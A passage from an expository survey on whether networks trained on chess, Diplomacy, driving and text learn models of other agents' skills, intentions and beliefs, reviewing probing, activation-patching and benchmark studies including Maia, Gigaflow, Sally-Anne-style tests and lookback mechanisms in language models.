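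Including both ratings makes sense because people may play differently against stronger opponents. If they do, a good predictor has to capture how a player's moves depend on the opponent, which is closer to second-order theory of mind than anything in AlphaZero's objective. But it is hard to say how much Maia has learned about this. *Playing Dumb* (2026) examines how Maia-2 imitates players of different strengths, but it always sets the two ratings equal, so its experiments can't isolate the effect of the opponent's rating.

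The Maia networks also don't have to infer a player's skill, because it is given to them. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, studied a small language model that had to infer skill while learning to predict the next character in written records of games, without access to the ratings. Karvonen first trained a linear probe to estimate the rating of the player with the white pieces after 25 to 35 turns. This was a poor test, because most players in the data had such similar ratings that even a probe on a randomly initialised network was off by only 215 points on average. He then used the probe to separate players below 1550 from players above 2050, and it did significantly better on the trained network than on a random one.

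Karvonen says the network estimates a player's skill because this helps it predict the next character. A player who has just given away a piece for nothing is likely to make more mistakes. Karvonen adds that, in the last layers, the estimate influences which move the network selects. If so, the network has an agent model of the player. Leela, which trains on stronger chess and plays far better, has no comparable reason to estimate anyone's skill.

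The Go program KataGo offers a similar contrast. Its main network learned from self-play. *Matilda* (2026), which describes a chess system guided by predictions of human moves, notes that KataGo also has a network trained to imitate people, which predicts human moves for a given playing strength and historical era.

These comparisons support the view that the data and the objective determine what a network learns about its opponent. But the share of moves a program predicts correctly is only a rough measure of what it has learned about people. Stockfish simply looks for the best move and plays very differently from amateurs, yet Maia matches amateurs' moves only about five percentage points more often than Stockfish does. That figure is an estimate based on *Learning to Imitate with Less* (2025), which describes a 2.5-point improvement as around half of Maia's advantage over Stockfish.

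Individual players are harder to model than rating groups. *Matilda* reports that retraining Maia on one person's games improved its predictions of that person's moves by four to five percentage points, but only with at least 5,000 games. With around 1,000 games, the ordinary Maia was often better. Some of the remaining error is unavoidable, because the same person may choose a different move in the same position on another day, as *Learning to Imitate with Less* points out.

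*A Behavior-Based Knowledge Representation Improves Prediction of Players' Moves in Chess* (2025) notes another limit, which is that Maia does not explicitly model the thinking behind a move. Both players see the whole board, so neither can be wrong about where a piece is, as Sally is wrong about where the marble is, but a player can wrongly believe a piece is safe. Training on human games rewards a network for anticipating such errors. The network could do this by representing what the player has overlooked, or just by learning which kinds of threat players at that level tend to miss.

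### Playing at odds, and playing with more than one opponent

Knowledge of human weaknesses is most useful in positions that lose against perfect play. Suppose the chess program Leela starts a game against a club player without its queen. Every move loses against perfect play, so an equilibrium strategy could choose any of them. But one move may lose to any sensible reply, while another loses only to a reply that 60 per cent of club players would find. A program with a model of club players would choose the second move and avoid losing to that reply 40 per cent of the time. Self-play from the same starting position would teach the program little about this choice, because its training opponent would nearly always find the reply.

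The guarantee does not hold when there are more than two players. In the board game Diplomacy, seven players negotiate in private and then all move at once. Two of them can agree to attack a third, who may then lose no matter how well she plays. As in cooperative games, programs that train only with each other can also settle on customs that people do not share.

Meta's program Cicero, presented in 2022, therefore started from human data. It combined a language model for the negotiations with a planning component that predicted what the other players would do, based on how people usually play and what they had said in conversation. In 40 games against people in an online league, it ranked in the top 10 per cent of those who had played more than once. Its designers built the program to predict other players, as Petran and Edelkamp did with their heat map. Cicero therefore shows that modelling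 people is useful in Diplomacy, but not that a network would learn to do so from reward alone.

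## What does training to drive teach a network about other road users?

A driver has to take account of other drivers all the time, whereas a chess program can play well without knowing anything about its opponent. It is less clear that a network has to model other drivers to drive. The word "autopilot" is confusing here because people use it both for the device that holds an aircraft on course and for systems that steer cars through traffic.

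### The control loop of an aircraft

The Sperry Corporation developed the first aircraft autopilot in 1912. It took readings from a gyroscope and moved the elevators and rudder to keep the plane level and on a compass course. A simple loop for holding altitude works the same way.

1. Measure the altitude.
2. Subtract it from the target to get the error e.
3. Climb at a rate of k × e, or descend if e is negative.
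4. Start again.

Suppose the target is 3,000 metres, the plane is at 2,980 and k is 0.1 per second. The error is 20 metres, so the plane climbs at 2 metres per second. A second later the error is about 18 metres and the climb slows to 1.8. After ten seconds the plane is about 7 metres too low. A steady downdraught of 1 metre per second would leave it 10 metres too low for good, because only an error of 10 makes the loop climb fast enough to compensate. Engineers therefore often add a second term, which grows for as long as the error lasts:

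climb rate = k × e + m × (sum of past errors).

The formula contains a target, measured altitudes and two constants, none of which represents another agent. If the wake of another aircraft pushes the plane down, the loop corrects the error the same way it would after a gust of wind.

A similar loop can keep a car at a set distance from the car in front. One of its inputs depends on another driver, but the loop only reacts to the gap, without predicting anything. Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* that a rule of this kind can work in most traffic but fail badly in the rare scenes where it is unsafe. How much more a network learns depends on how engineers train it.

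| Method | Source of experience | Training objective |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | Recordings of a driver | Match the driver's action at each moment |
| Motion forecasting | Recordings of traffic | Predict paths close to those that road users took |
| Self-play | Simulated traffic that the network itself controls | Reach destinations without crashing |

### Copying a driver

In behaviour cloning, other road users matter only through their effect on the recorded driver. If the driver brakes because a cyclist is about to swerve, the network can lower its error by using any cue that predicts the braking, and the cyclist is only one such cue.

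De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, illustrate the danger with a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. A network that sees the dashboard can learn to brake when the light is on. It matches the recordings almost perfectly but drives badly, because the light is an effect of braking, not a reason for it.

The driver's previous action can mislead a network in the same way. Suppose a recording has ten frames a second and the driver brakes for three seconds when a pedestrian steps out. In 29 of the 30 braking frames, the driver was already braking in the frame before. A network that repeats the previous action gets those 29 right and misses only the first, where it needed to respond to the pedestrian. When this network drives by itself, it never starts to brake because it only repeats what it was already doing.

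De Haan and colleagues tested the idea behind the dashboard-light thought experiment on two simulated control tasks and three Atari games. They trained pairs of identical networks on the same demonstrations, but gave one network in each pair the previous action as an extra input. The networks with the extra input needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as the others, or never did. In Pong, the network with the extra input predicted the expert's moves more accurately but scored fewer points.

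One group trained networks to drive in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. A network that received its car's past positions predicted unseen recordings better than one that did not, but it drove worse in the game. It averaged 6.49 collisions, compared with 3.38 for the other network, although these numbers varied widely. It also needed 2.94 interventions, compared with 1.30.

These experiments are old and mostly small, and they show that the failure can happen, not how common it is in current systems. They do expose a difficulty for agent models. A network needs a record of the past to infer what kind of driver it is facing, but the same record may reveal the last action of the driver it is imitating, which is a much easier cue to use. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls this the copycat problem. As a remedy, de Haan and colleagues propose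 training one network that can work with any subset of its inputs, then finding the right subset by letting the network act or by asking an expert what to do in selected situations.

### Forecasting where others will go

Forecasting networks predict the paths of road users over the next few seconds, but they differ in how they treat several road users at once. Suppose two cars, A and B, reach a point where two lanes merge. In the recordings, each car goes first in half of the cases, and they never go at the same time.

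- A *marginal* forecast treats each car separately and gives each a 50 per cent chance of going first. Multiplying the two gives a 25 per cent chance that both go, which never happens.
- A *joint* forecast gives probabilities to pairs of paths: 50 per cent for A first and 50 per cent for B first.
- A *conditional* forecast gives the probability of B's path for a given path of A. If A goes, B waits.

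Recordings can make the conditional forecast misleading, even though it seems to be what A's driver needs. In the yielding game, the two types of driver yield with probability 0.9 and 0.2 and are equally common. Suppose the people in the recordings could recognise the first type, perhaps by eye contact, and only ever pulled out in front of them. In the recordings, 90 per cent of drivers would then yield when somebody pulled out. But if a network that cannot see eye contact pulled out every time, only 55 per cent would yield. The forecast misleads because, as with the dashboard light, the recorded action was partly an effect of what the network has to predict.

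*Causal Agents* (Roelofs, Sun and colleagues, 2022) tested whether forecasts depend on the right road users, using the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a large collection of real traffic scenes. Five people watched each scene and marked everyone who might have influenced the car that recorded it. On average, 13 per cent of road users were marked by at least one person. The researchers then deleted the rest and had several research models forecast the recording car's path again.

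Each model predicted six possible paths, and its error was the average distance between the real path and the closest of the six. The deletion should have made no difference, but it changed the error in a scene by an average of 0.07 to 0.23 metres, depending on the model, or 25 to 38 per cent of the original error. These figures count improvements as well as declines. In one model, 43 per cent of the forecasts improved, and the average error rose only from 0.376 to 0.395 metres.

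| Road users deleted | Average change in error |
|---|---|
| Everyone marked as an influence | 0.145 m |
| The same number of unmarked road users | 0.051 m |
| All unmarked road users | 0.131 m |

The models were therefore almost three times as sensitive to the relevant road users as to an equal number of irrelevant ones. We would expect even a perfect model to show some of that difference, because a car with nobody in its way might have taken another path, but the error is still measured against the path it actually took.

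Roelofs and colleagues suggest several reasons for the unwanted sensitivity. Nearly empty scenes may have been rare in training. The models may also have used other vehicles to work out where the road was, even though they had a map. A row of parked cars can improve a forecast in this way without the network learning anything about a driver's mind. Joint forecasting did not help either, as the joint version of one model was more sensitive than the marginal version, at 34.5 per cent against 26.6 per cent.

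Jeon and colleagues found a similar weakness in networks that choose actions. When they removed all other vehicles, which should make driving easier, the networks left the road more often. More training data reduced the problem.

### Traffic made of copies

Unlike a recording, a simulator can show what another driver would have done if the car had acted differently. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) trained a network at Apple in a simulator called Gigaflow, without any human driving data. The network drove 1.6 billion simulated kilometres in under ten days. Each simulated world held up to 150 road users, and the same network controlled all of them, including cyclists and pedestrians.

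Training rewarded drivers for reaching goals and penalized them for such things as collisions, running red lights and harsh acceleration. The researchers gave each driver its own random weights for the parts of the reward so that the drivers would behave differently. A driver with a low weight on red lights was likely to run them, and a rare few drove against the traffic. Each driver received its own weights and its vehicle's size and handling as input, but could not see other drivers' weights or destinations. Its best action therefore depended partly on traits of other drivers that it could not see.

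The network had no memory. It chose each action from the current positions, directions and speeds of nearby road users, so it could infer something about a particular driver only from that information, not from how that driver had behaved earlier.

The network still drove very well in simulation, beating the previous best systems on three driving benchmarks it had not trained on, even though each of those systems was specialised for one benchmark. In 44,097 scenes from the Waymo data it had 187 collisions, and Cusumano-Towner and colleagues judged only five to be both avoidable and its fault. In scripted tests it turned left across the road if an oncoming car yielded and waited if the car did not. This shows that it reacts to what another car does, which it could do without representing what the driver intends.

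In its own simulator, the network averaged more than 3 million kilometres between incidents, compared with about 829,000 kilometres per police-reported crash for people in the United States. But every car there was a copy of the same network, with its weights set to prioritize safety, so the figure mainly measures how safely cautious copies drive around each other.

Driving well among copies of itself is a weaker achievement for a network than playing chess well against them. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) notes that driving is probably not a zero-sum game. Both drivers lose in a crash, so the minimax guarantee does not apply. Gigaflow's road users are also limited in variety. According to *SHRED* (2026), they all move by the same physical model and differ mainly in their settings. *SPACeR* (2025) warns that self-play can produce drivers that behave unpredictably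 and cannot coordinate safely with people.

### Who gives way

An attempt to reproduce Gigaflow gives an example of such a mismatch. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) trained much smaller networks on a map of Tartu, Estonia. They set up 63 scenes in which a car on a main road and a car on a side road would collide if neither changed speed. A line on the side road marked where its driver should give way. The same network controlled both cars.

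There were no collisions, but the car on the main road gave way in 59 per cent of scenes, although a person driving it would expect the other car to wait. Hiding the line from the network changed the outcome in only one scene. The copies had some consistent way, other than the traffic rule, to settle who went first.

The network also drove among scripted drivers on a standard benchmark. Sometimes it pulled out to overtake while another car was coming towards it. Both cars braked, and then neither did anything to resolve the situation. Sisask and colleagues list relying too much on others to cooperate as one of the network's faults.

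They also recorded which drivers crashed during training. Each driver had a random weight between 0 and 1 for avoiding collisions. In the table, a reckless driver is one whose weight was below 0.1. The 49 per cent of collisions involving a reckless driver are assumed to include the 8 per cent in which both drivers were reckless.

| Pair of drivers | Share of all pairs | Share of collisions | Collisions relative to an average pair |
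|---|---|---|---|
| Both reckless | 1% | 8% | 8 times |
| One reckless | 18% | 41% | 2.3 times |
| Neither reckless | 81% | 51% | 0.6 times |

If one driver is reckless, a more careful partner makes a collision much less likely but does not bring the risk down to normal. Sisask and colleagues suggest that there is a limit to how much one driver can do to prevent a collision. The careful drivers may also have been unable to tell who was reckless, since this network, like Gigaflow's, received information only about the present moment. To separate the two explanations, researchers could check whether careful drivers keep a greater distance from reckless ones before the reckless drivers have done anything dangerous.

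The network gave way to pedestrians already walking over a crossing in 85 per cent of scenes, mostly by passing behind them, but it stopped for only 39 per cent of those waiting to cross. A pedestrian's movement shows where he is going, but if he is standing still, his wish to cross has to be inferred. The reward included nothing for letting a waiting person cross, so training did not encourage the network to make that inference.

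These networks scored far below Gigaflow's on the same benchmark, so they may have faults that Gigaflow's does not. Adding human examples, as Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) do in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, might correct the mismatch with people.

### Looking inside driving networks

Jeon and colleagues used linear probes to find out what driving networks represent about the vehicles around them. They examined one network trained by behavior cloning, one trained on reward and one trained to forecast. The probes predicted which square of an 8-by-8 grid another vehicle would occupy one to four seconds later. The probes were more accurate with the networks' internal activations than with the raw input, so the networks had computed something useful for predicting future positions.

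This may be little more than extrapolation. A car at 50 kilometres an hour covers about 14 metres in a second, and if it is going straight, its current position and speed are enough to predict where it will be. Turns depend more on what the driver intends, and for turning vehicles the cloned network's advantage over the raw input was much smaller. In scenes that ended in a collision, the signal for the area close to the car became clearly stronger only in the last second, too late to avoid the crash.

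The researchers then shifted a network's activations for one vehicle towards a different future position and used a second probe to read the path that the network planned for its own car. The plan changed in 36 of 59 cases for the cloned network, 37 of 58 for the one trained on reward and 40 of 64 for the forecaster. Some plans moved away from a vehicle that now seemed to be in the way. This is good evidence that the networks use information about where other vehicles will be. But the experiment measured the decoded plan, not how the car then drove. It also tested future positions rather than hidden traits like patience or a destination.

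It is hard to find studies that probe driving networks for information about what other drivers want or believe. *Speed in the Blind Spot* (2026) probes for information about speed in models that combine images and text.

### Merging into a lane

A lane merge shows how much a network could miss if it represents only positions and speeds. Suppose the network's car is on a slip road and will reach the main lane in four seconds, at the same time as another car, B. B is travelling at 19 metres per second. It may have held that speed all along, or it may have slowed from 20 over the last second to make room. If it keeps slowing at that rate, it will cover 68 metres in the next four seconds instead of 76, leaving 8 metres of extra space.

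A network that receives only current positions and speeds cannot tell these two drivers apart. It needs either B's acceleration as an input or a memory of B's earlier speed. To predict what B will do before B starts to slow down, it needs a longer record, such as whether B let somebody else in a minute ago. Each kind of training encourages the network to keep such information for a different reason.

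| Training | What the objective measures in the merge | What would help the network |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | Whether the recorded driver pulls out or waits | The signs that this driver used, such as B slowing down; the driver's own last action may do instead |
| Motion forecasting | The path that B takes | Whether B is slowing down and, for a joint forecast, which of B's paths go with which of the car's own |
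| Self-play | Whether the car gets through without a crash | Whether B will make room *if the car pulls out* |

Self-play comes closest to rewarding the right distinction, because the network can pull out and be trained on what happens next. For this it only has to tell apart drivers who will make room and drivers who won't, without representing why.

As with the headlights in the yielding game, the reason matters only when it changes the best action. If a lorry blocks the view of B's driver, for example, edging forward into view could help. But Sisask and colleagues trained their networks with perfect information about nearby objects. If no driver in training overlooks a car because its view is blocked, the objective cannot reward a network for tracking what others have seen. Gigaflow hides some road users from its drivers, so tracking this might help there, but its scripted tests varied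 the other car's actions without varying what its driver could see.

A traffic version of the Sally-Anne test could check whether a network keeps track of what another driver has seen. In one scene, a driver on the main road sees a car on the slip road before a lorry moves between them. In the other, the lorry is there from the start, so the driver never sees the car. The final positions and speeds are the same in both. A network that uses only the current line of sight would predict the same behaviour in both scenes, while one that keeps a record of what the driver has seen could predict that the driver will make room in the first and drive on in the second.

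## Does learning to predict text produce models of minds?

Researchers can give a language model the original Sally-Anne test, because the test is a story, but they would have to adapt it to traffic for a driving network. Language models learn mainly by predicting the next token in human-written text, and people write a great deal about what others want, know and wrongly believe.

### Authors and characters

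Suppose a story reaches the words "Sally comes back and looks in the". In half of the stories like it, Sally saw Anne move the marble from the basket to the box, and the next word is "box" 95 per cent of the time. In the other half, Sally did not see the move, and the next word is "basket" 95 per cent of the time. A model that doesn't use what Sally saw can do no better than give each word a probability of 0.5, for a log loss of 1 bit. A model that uses this information can reduce its average loss to 0.29 bits. Training to predict text therefore rewards tracking what Sally saw, even if no decision depends on it.

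Jacob Andreas applied similar reasoning to authors in *Language Models as Agent Models* (2022). A language model never observes what an author believes or wants, but the text depends on both. An article by someone who thinks the Earth is flat will continue differently from an astronomer's. Andreas argued that a model can infer such traits from the opening of a text and use them to predict the rest, and that models of the time already did so, though unreliably. Karvonen's chess model, which estimates a player's skill from the moves so far, is a small example.

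Characters are one step further removed, because Sally does whatever her author makes her do. The author knows where the marble is but usually wants Sally to act on what Sally herself knows. Predicting the story therefore rewards a model for tracking Sally's belief only to the extent that authors track it.

The main objection is that a model may be able to predict stories about false beliefs from regularities in their wording, without representing what anyone believes. Many textbooks and articles describe the Sally-Anne test, so a model could have memorised the answer. New stories often contain a phrase such as "does not see", and a model could learn to choose the earlier location whenever that phrase appears. On every story that fits the pattern, this rule lowers the loss as much as a record of the character's belief would. Training on the remaining stories may do little to teach the model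 more, because so few words depend on a character's false belief that predicting them correctly barely lowers the average loss.

### Spontaneous emergence and transparent bags

In February 2023, the psychologist Michal Kosinski posted a paper called *Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models*. He had tested a series of models on false-belief stories and, as Wagner and colleagues recount, claimed that theory of mind had emerged in those that came after GPT-3. The emergence was "spontaneous" because nobody had trained the models for it.

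Later that month, the cognitive scientist Tomer Ullman replied with *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*. In one of Kosinski's stories, a bag full of popcorn is labeled "chocolate", and a person who has not looked inside should believe the label. Ullman made the bag transparent, but the model still answered that the person would believe it contained chocolate.

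Kosinski's paper appeared in a journal in 2024 under a more cautious title, *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks*. A model now got credit for a task only if it correctly answered eight versions of a story, including some in which the character's belief was true. GPT-4 solved 75 per cent of the tasks.

The form of the question also mattered. *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (Zhu, Zhang and Wang, 2024) includes a table of scores on BigToM, a set of stories in which something changes and the main character may or may not notice. The table covers only stories in which the character's belief is false. Each question has two possible answers, so guessing would score 50 per cent.

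| Model | What does the character believe? | What will the character do? | What does the character believe, judging by her actions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 69% | 19% | 45% |
| Claude 2 | 75% | 36% | 50% |
| GPT-4 | 98% | 81% | 53% |

GPT-3.5 could often identify what a mistaken character believed, but then predicted that she would act as if she knew the facts. When her belief was true, it predicted her action correctly 97 per cent of the time. If it represented her belief at all, it rarely used that to predict her actions. GPT-4 mostly did use the character's belief to predict her actions, but its accuracy was close to chance when it had to infer a belief from an action.

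### Harder tests

Newer models score nearly perfectly on some tests of this kind. One study in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) tested for the "curse of knowledge", the tendency to let what one knows affect one's judgement of what somebody else believes. The models had to estimate how likely a character was to believe that an object was in each of several containers. GPT-5 was almost always right and showed no such bias. GPT-4o-mini gave the correct container a probability of only 12 to 35 per cent, apparently because it was estimating where the object could be.

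Wagner and colleagues think that such tests leave out half of the ability. A person first has to notice that a situation calls for thinking about somebody's beliefs, and then work out what those beliefs are. A question such as "Where does Sally think the marble is?" already makes it clear that Sally's beliefs matter, so it tests only the second step. When Wagner and colleagues asked models which order of belief each question in two benchmarks required, GPT-4o was nearly perfect.

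*Beyond Sally-Anne* (Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues, 2026) replaced questions with a game. Two copies of a model each receive a profession and the same list of four words, and have to choose the same word without communicating. One word fits the first player's profession, one fits the second's, one fits both loosely and one fits neither. A chef and a gardener might see *saucepan*, *spade*, *herbs* and *Monday*. The best choice depends on what each player knows.

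| What the players know | Expected choice | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Each knows the other's profession | *herbs* | It is what they have in common |
| Only the chef knows the other's profession | *spade* | The gardener cannot aim for a chef's word, so the chef has to adapt |
| Neither knows the other's profession | *Monday* | It does not depend on anybody's profession |

The instructions tell both players exactly who knows what. Each of the 14 models played 90 games. Gemini 3.1 Pro made the expected choice in nearly all games of the first two kinds. Most other models did so in only 20 to 30 per cent of games in which one player knew more, typically because the better-informed player failed to account for the other's lack of information. Two players choosing at random would both pick the expected word about 6 per cent of the time. When neither player knew the other's profession, even Gemini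 3.1 Pro did poorly unless it was prompted to consider what the other player knew.

This last condition is an imperfect test because a chef who sees *spade* on the list could guess that the other player is a gardener and sensibly choose *herbs*. But in most failures, a player simply chose the word for its own profession. Gemini 3.1 Pro may also have had an advantage, because it wrote the scenarios and judged the models' reasoning as well as playing. It was the only frontier model in the comparison, and companies have released newer ones since.

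### Reading and editing a character's belief

Scores alone can't show whether a model internally represents what a character believes. Zhu and colleagues looked for such a representation in Mistral-7B-Instruct, a model with about seven billion parameters. In one of their stories, Noor fills a jug with oat milk, and a coworker swaps it for almond milk. Noor sees the swap in only one of the story's two versions. The researchers added a statement to each story and trained linear probes on the model's attention heads, the parts of a layer that carry out attention in parallel. Some probes predicted whether the statement was true, and others predicted whether the character believed it.

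| Version | Statement | True? | Does Noor believe it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noor sees the swap | The jug contains almond milk | Yes | Yes |
| Noor sees the swap | The jug contains oat milk | No | No |
| Noor does not see the swap | The jug contains almond milk | Yes | No |
| Noor does not see the swap | The jug contains oat milk | No | Yes |

Noor believes a statement if it is true and she saw the swap, or if it is false and she did not. This is a parity of two facts, which no weighted sum of them can give, so a linear probe can find the answer only if the model has already combined them. Probes on most heads did no better than chance, but those on a group of heads in the middle layers were more than 80 per cent accurate. As in the food task with the dominant agent, the label is open to interpretation, because the same heads might combine the phrase "does not see" with the order in which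 the story mentions the two kinds of milk.

Zhu and colleagues then shifted the activations along directions taken from the probes while the model answered questions about what characters believed.

| Shift | Correct when the belief is true | Correct when it is false | Correct in both versions of a story |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 33% | 31% |
| In a random direction | 97% | 33% | 32% |
| Towards "the character believes this" | 96% | 30% | 29% |
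| Away from "this is true" | 84% | 49% | 41% |
| Towards "the character believes this, but it is false" | 85% | 66% | 58% |

Without help, the model did worse than guessing on false beliefs, although its middle layers contained information about them. The last shift made it use this information, or at least answer as if it did. A simpler explanation is that the shift pushed the model towards whichever answer contradicted the facts, which would help with false beliefs and hurt with true ones. On these questions, the model gained 33 points on false beliefs and lost only 10 on true ones, which counts against this explanation. But when it had to infer a belief from an action, with the same shift it gained 22 points on false beliefs and lost 30 on true ones.

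The direction for the character's belief had no useful effect by itself. A probe can evidently read a belief from a direction that the model does not rely on to answer.

### How a model looks up who knows what

Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, traced the whole path from story to answer, mainly in Llama-3-70B-Instruct. In a typical story, Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer, and then Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee. The model has to say what Carla believes the cup contains.

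The mechanism Prakash and colleagues describe depends on how attention selects information. The model computes a list of numbers called a query for each position in the text and compares it with a list called a key from each earlier position. The better the query matches a key, the more information the model copies from that earlier position to the later one.

1. It marks each character and object by order of appearance. Bob and the bottle are "first", and Carla and the cup are "second".
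2. It copies these marks to the position of the drink that goes with them. The position of "coffee" now holds the marks for the second character and the second object, together with a mark for the second drink.
3. When the question mentions Carla and the cup, the model copies their marks to the final position, where the answer will appear.
4. Attention from the final position finds the drink whose stored marks match. It brings back only the mark "second drink", and not yet the word.
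5. A further step of attention uses this mark to find the word "coffee".

Prakash and colleagues call each of these lookups a lookback. It works like a cloakroom ticket, with one half left on the coat and the other given to the owner so that the two can be matched later. They suggest that training on text favours this method because a model has to process a story before it is clear which details later predictions will depend on. It can store the information with a label and fetch it if it becomes relevant.

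The best evidence comes from copying activations between stories. In a second story, Carla appears first and fills her cup with tea. The correct answer is "tea", the first drink in that story. The researchers copied the activations at the final position from this story into the original one. Copying them after layer 56 changed the answer from "coffee" to "tea", so the final position already held the word itself by then. Copying them between layers 34 and 52 changed the answer to "beer", which is wrong for both stories but is the first drink in the original. At those layers, the final position must therefore have held something like "first drink" rather than the word itself.

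So far the task has only required tracking who filled what. If neither character can see the other, the correct answer to "What does Bob believe the *cup* contains?" is "unknown". Adding the sentence "Bob can observe Carla's actions" changes the correct answer to "coffee". The model handles this with another lookback, creating a mark at the sentence about who can see whom. Later positions use a copy of the mark to retrieve information about Carla.

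The researchers again tested this by copying activations, this time from a story in which Bob could see Carla into one in which he could not. Copying the activations from the visibility sentence changed the model's answer from "unknown" to the drink only up to about layer 23. Copying the activations from the question and answer worked only after layer 31. Between those layers, neither worked alone, but copying both did. This would be expected if the lookup takes place in those layers and needs matching information from both parts of the text.

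The language model keeps an internal record of what Bob can see, which can't be determined from the cup alone, and uses it to say what he believes. This record is an agent model by the definition in the first section, and the experiments show its use more directly than a probe could. It is a modest agent model, though, because the stories state who can see whom, so the language model doesn't have to infer this from a closed door or a turned back. Bob can also be ignorant in these stories but not mistaken, although Prakash and colleagues report that the mechanism also appears in BigToM stories, where characters do have false beliefs. They tested 80 stories, all of which the model answered correctly, so the results don't show what happens when it fails. They also could not determine exactly what the visibility lookback retrieves, because with only two characters several possibilities have the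 same effect.

### Reinforcement training on theory-of-mind tests

If predicting text gives small models only a weak grasp of beliefs, training them directly on theory-of-mind questions might improve that grasp. *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind* (Sarangi and Salam, 2025) tested this with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The model wrote out its reasoning and then an answer. It received a reward of 1 if the answer was right and another 0.1 for using the required format.

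Sarangi and Salam trained the model on three sets of questions. Hi-ToM consists of stories made from templates, with questions up to the fourth order. FANToM consists of conversations that people join and leave, and ExploreToM consists of stories that a program selected for difficulty. They kept a fourth set, OpenToM, out of training, along with the FANToM questions whose answer is a list of all the characters who know something. The scores are percentages of correct answers. The untrained model also reasoned step by step.

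| Training | Hi-ToM | FANToM | ExploreToM | OpenToM (held back) | FANToM lists (held back) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.4 | 27.0 | 57.5 | 59.2 | 43.0 |
| Hi-ToM | 82.9 | 18.5 | 56.9 | 59.9 | 45.8 |
| FANToM | 41.7 | 91.5 | 54.4 | 59.9 | 40.9 |
| ExploreToM | 37.1 | 14.5 | 85.1 | 60.0 | 43.2 |
| All three | 81.2 | 92.0 | 81.1 | 59.4 | 41.8 |

Each model improved greatly on the sets it was trained on but hardly at all on the others. Even the model that learned to answer FANToM's yes-or-no questions very well did not improve on questions requiring lists about the same kind of conversation.

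The results for Hi-ToM were stranger, because the trained model scored higher on higher-order questions. Before this training, the model did best on first-order questions, at 65.8 per cent, and scored 34.2 per cent on fourth-order ones. After training on the first three orders, it scored 73.3, 77.5 and 86.7 per cent on those and 94.2 per cent on the fourth, on which it had not been trained. Sarangi and Salam concluded that it had found a pattern in the templates.

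Zhong, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *From Shortcuts to Reasoning*, identified a likely shortcut. When asked where Anne thinks Ben thinks Carl thinks the object is, a program can ignore Ben and Carl and answer with the object's location when Anne left. This rule scores 95 per cent on Hi-ToM overall and 99 per cent on third-order and fourth-order questions. It closely resembles the shortcut of using the first character's container in Wang and Wang's stories.

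Zhong and colleagues checked eight sets of questions for shortcuts. They asked a language model to propose simple rules, measured how well each rule did, and looked for telltale words. Four sets failed, including all three that Sarangi and Salam had used for training. Zhong and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train the same 7B model on OpenToM, which had passed. Its score rose from 67.5 to 70.4 per cent on another set, ToMATO, and from 62.0 to 71.0 per cent on ExploreToM. Training it instead to produce the right answers without reasoning lowered its ToMATO score to 56.8 per cent and raised its ExploreToM score only to 63.5 per cent.

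A model trained by reinforcement learning on OpenToM's first-order questions alone answered 74 per cent of second-order questions correctly, up from 46 per cent before training.

The failure in 2025 is therefore better evidence about the training questions than about what a small model can learn. Still, accuracy improved much less on the new sets than on OpenToM itself, where it rose from 46 to 89 per cent. The larger of the two gains on new sets was on ExploreToM, which has its own shortcuts. Even a set that passes the check may contain shortcuts that nobody has thought of.

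### Hide-and-seek against opponents with known beliefs

All of these questions have fixed answers. In a game, an opponent's beliefs change in response to what the model does, and normally nobody can check what they are. *Beyond Successful Play* (Xie, Zhao and Wilson, 2026) used programs as opponents, so the researchers could read each opponent's beliefs at every moment.

In this simple form of hide-and-seek, both players choose one of two places at the same time. The seeker gains 1 point if the choices match and loses 1 if they don't, and the hider's points are the reverse. A match lasts 50 rounds. The simplest of the three main opponents, level 0, estimates how often the model chooses each place. Level 1 treats the model as a level-0 learner and predicts its choices accordingly. Level 2 allows for the model being either a level-0 or a level-1 learner.

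Xie and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on records of past games. For each round, the correct answer was the best reply to what the opponent actually did. Playing as seeker against the level-2 opponent, the model lost an average of 13.5 points per match before fine-tuning and gained an average of 2.3 afterward. As hider, it lost an average of 14.4 points before fine-tuning and 1.2 afterward.

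The model may have improved simply by becoming harder to predict, without learning to predict its opponent. Hide-and-seek is a zero-sum game in which a player who tosses a coin each round has an average score of 0 against any opponent. Before training, the model won only 36 or 37 per cent of rounds, so the opponent was predicting and exploiting its habits. After training, it won 52 per cent as seeker and 49 per cent as hider. Each result comes from 20 matches, over which a coin-tosser's average score would usually fall between −3 and +3.

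Training can also teach a model to exploit simple habits. A related network, trained further by reinforcement learning, won 88 per cent of rounds as seeker against a program that repeats a winning choice and switches after a loss. Beating that program requires only the result of the last round. The network won 51 per cent against the level-2 opponent and 41 per cent against GPT-5.4.

To test for beliefs directly, Xie and colleagues asked a model how likely its opponent thought the model was to choose a particular place. They used a separate version of the fine-tuned model that had learned to write out a prediction before acting, and whose payoffs had also improved. On six recorded games of ten rounds, its reports had a mean squared error of 0.0161, worse than the 0.0105 from always answering 0.5. This constant guess is hard to beat because the opponents' beliefs were rarely far from 0.5,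 but a model that tracked those beliefs well would have beaten it.

The fine-tuning taught the model to give the opponent's type of strategy, its next move and the best reply, but not to report what the opponent believed or how likely it was to choose each place. Better play doesn't require an exact estimate either, because every estimate on the same side of 50 per cent leads to the same choice, as with the threshold in the yielding game.

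### Using a belief and inferring one

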